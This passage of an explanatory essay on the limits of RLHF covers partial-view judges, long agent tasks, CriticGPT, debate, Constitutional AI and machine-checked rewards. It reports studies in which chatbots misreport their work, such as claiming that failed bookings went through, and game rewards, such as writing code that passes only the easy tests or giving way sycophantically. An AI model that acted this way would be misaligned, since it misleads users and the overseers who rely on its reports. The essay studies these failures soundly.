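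They proved that at least one of these faults must appear whenever training on a partial view leads to behaviour that is not truly the best, and the best behaviour does not look best to the judge. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that training is ideal, and that comparisons are unlimited, so more data doesn't remove the problem. The same argument applies to DPO, because it learns from the same comparisons.

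A developer could try to correct for what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations where they knew the judge's beliefs exactly. The corrected training produced the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary training had failed, but they attribute one success to luck. In some situations, the judge's comparisons cannot contain the information needed for the correction. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's choices can't show how much the user would mind the difference.

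Showing judges more of what happened would be a more direct remedy. A developer could pay for a full investigation of some tasks and use cheaper, partial judgements for the rest. Judges could also question the agent about what it did, but they would need a way to check its answers.

### When a task takes hours

These problems get worse as chatbots take on longer tasks. A person can read a two-paragraph answer in a minute. An agent that spends an afternoon reorganising a company's files may run 200 commands and then write a short summary. A judge with ten minutes would have three seconds to check each command, and will probably read the summary instead.

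A rater who cannot check an agent's work depends on the agent's own account of it. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. A later complaint might expose the lie, but a developer who trains on ratings from the end of the conversation would never connect the complaint to the rating.

Long tasks also make good feedback more expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that a fixed budget pays for fewer judgements if each conversation is long, so developers will tend to have less feedback on the work that is hardest to check. Developers can also learn little from a single rating at the end about which of the 200 commands caused a fault.

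Asking the agent whether it is sure is not a reliable check either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong. A supervisor who challenges a correct decision could then lead the agent to abandon it, and would think an error had been corrected. The paper suggests training models to keep their answers when they are highly confident, and designing challenges that separate "this is wrong" from "I would prefer something else". It reports only the models' behaviour, so its explanation that RLHF taught them to give way is plausible but unproven.

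### What better practice can mend

In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the known problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could address with better RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a method other than RLHF to overcome. They described the boundary as soft. The table lists some of these problems alongside evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Problem | Casper and colleagues' view in 2023 | Later evidence |
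|---|---|---|
| Raters don't represent users | Tractable | OpenAI consulted people in 19 countries, but all of them had to read English |
| Raters reward agreement with mistaken views | Tractable | The preference for agreement varied widely between the groups of raters that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared |
| The reward model goes out of date as the chatbot changes | Tractable | One of Nie and colleagues' reward models soon did little better than guessing, but developers can retrain with fresh data |
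| Good judgements are expensive | Fundamental | Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons |
| People can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | A panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's written replies above other physicians', so fewer people are now clearly better than the model they judge |
| People can be misled | Fundamental | Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to repair a relationship |
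| A chatbot exploits faults in its reward | Fundamental | A stronger grader greatly reduced the undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it |

The division has mostly held up. Developers have made the most progress on problems they can solve by choosing raters more carefully or collecting judgements more often. The fundamental problems have become easier to measure and, in some cases, smaller.

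Casper and colleagues' classification of partial observation as tractable now looks doubtful. It is right if the developer can show the judge what is missing. But Lang and colleagues' results mean that otherwise the developer may be unable to correct the judgements afterwards, even with a perfect understanding of the judge.

Giving people more time to check an answer would not ensure that they find its errors. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. People also fail to recognise good answers. Suppose answer A is always worth 1 and answer B is worth 10, but raters recognise B's merit only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless. They will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though their average score would be 4 for B and 1 for A.

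Even if every reward during training is correct, a chatbot can learn something that only coincided with the right behaviour in the training examples, and then go wrong in a different situation. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using several safeguards that fail in different ways, since a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. They warn that such safeguards may be hard to find.

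### Models that help people find faults

Confirming an error that someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it unaided. OpenAI tried to make use of this with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what may be wrong with them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training.

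To train CriticGPT, researchers first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to explain each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the people judging already knew of at least one error that a good critique should mention.

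CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular programming library. The contractors were representative of the people whose judgements trained ChatGPT, but not of the best programmers available.

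CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the bad ones found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than contractors working without it.

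CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had already rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, other contractors read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers that poorly. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive but mistaken critique may have swayed some contractors. Even so, the first contractors had missed hundreds of errors.

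McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot trained on critic-assisted judgements would be better than one trained on ordinary judgements, because they considered the experiment too expensive. They also warned that a critic could remove some human biases while adding new ones, and a chatbot can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong graders supports that warning and suggests that the quality of the assistant matters a great deal.

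This method still needs a person to decide whether each complaint is valid and how much it matters. It works best for faults that a person can recognise once the critic points them out, such as a line of code that lets users open forbidden files. It helps less with faults spread across a large program, and McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code, not the work of agents. It can't help with an error that neither the critic nor the person understands.

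A related idea is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. McAleese and colleagues cite research on the same reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, in which judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A persuasive debater may mislead a judge, but an equally skilled opponent has a reason to expose an invented quotation. However, these judges were answering multiple-choice questions about short stories, which is very different from assessing an afternoon's work by an AI agent.

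### Judgements from written principles

A developer can also let a model make the judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels marking which replies were harmful. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution, such as instructions to identify anything unethical or dangerous in a reply.

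The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When someone asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommended an app. The researchers told the model to criticise its reply according to a principle, then rewrite it. In the new version, the model said hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated the process with principles drawn at random and fine-tuned a model on the final replies.

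In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with people's comparisons for helpfulness, then followed the same procedure as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. It also explained its objections instead of giving the evasive replies that had been a problem in Anthropic's earlier assistant. However, the comparison depended on a standard that people had chosen. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which was reasonable but favoured the behaviour they were trying to produce.

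People were also involved in almost every other part of the process. They wrote the principles, supplied the harmful prompts, made the comparisons for helpfulness and judged the finished assistant. The researchers admitted that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and thought a wider group should eventually revise them. Their method makes the human contribution smaller and easier to examine, since ten sentences are far easier to study than tens of thousands of ratings.

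Developers now use AI feedback for much more than harmlessness, including in OpenAI's rule-based rewards and the automated grading of answers against clinicians' rubrics. But a written standard doesn't guarantee good judgement. Rubrics built around pleasant-sounding values made Bhattacharjee and colleagues' model slightly more sycophantic.

AI feedback is best suited to standards that a model can apply by reading the answer. A model can usually tell whether a refusal lectures the user, but the principle "choose the more accurate answer" gives it no new way to find out which answer is more accurate. If the model judging the answers and the chatbot learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the judge will reward that claim more consistently than a group of people would. *Constitutional AI* similarly acknowledges that using AI to supervise AI can keep working only if the supervisor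 becomes more capable along with the model it supervises and remains faithful to what people intended.

### Answers that a machine can check

For some tasks, a computer can check an answer without relying on anyone's opinion. It can compare a sum with the known result, run a program on a set of tests, or check each step of a formal proof. A wrong total fails the check however confidently the answer is written. Nie and colleagues contrast such tasks, where checkable rewards have made reinforcement learning effective, with social conversation, where the aim is subjective and progress is harder to measure.

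A machine check is only as good as its specification. In discussing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward based on tests or a proof checker favours wrong answers, the check was badly specified, whereas a reward learned from ratings may be accurately reproducing what raters like. The programming half of Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment used two automatic rewards, neither of which could be influenced by a persuasive argument. When the reward required a program to pass all the tests, training made the model more accurate. When it required only the two easiest, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

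A person therefore has to decide what the tests should cover. For a program that calculates loan repayments, someone has to think of the customer who pays early, the month with no payment and the interest rate of zero. If the tests leave out those cases, a program that fails in them will still earn the full reward. A proof checker is stricter because it checks every step, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

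Checking only the final answer also leaves the explanation unchecked. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a model that guessed between the two options would be right half the time, and rewarding the correct choice would then reinforce whatever argument came with it. A student who asks for help with algebra needs the working as well as the number. The developer could have people or another model grade the working, but then arguments that only look sound would be a problem again.

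Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to check against. A prediction about how an investment will perform over ten years can be checked, but too late to be useful. Even when part of an answer can be checked promptly, the rest may matter more. A program can confirm that a chatbot calculated the monthly payments on a loan correctly, but a person still has to judge whether it should have advised the user to borrow the money.
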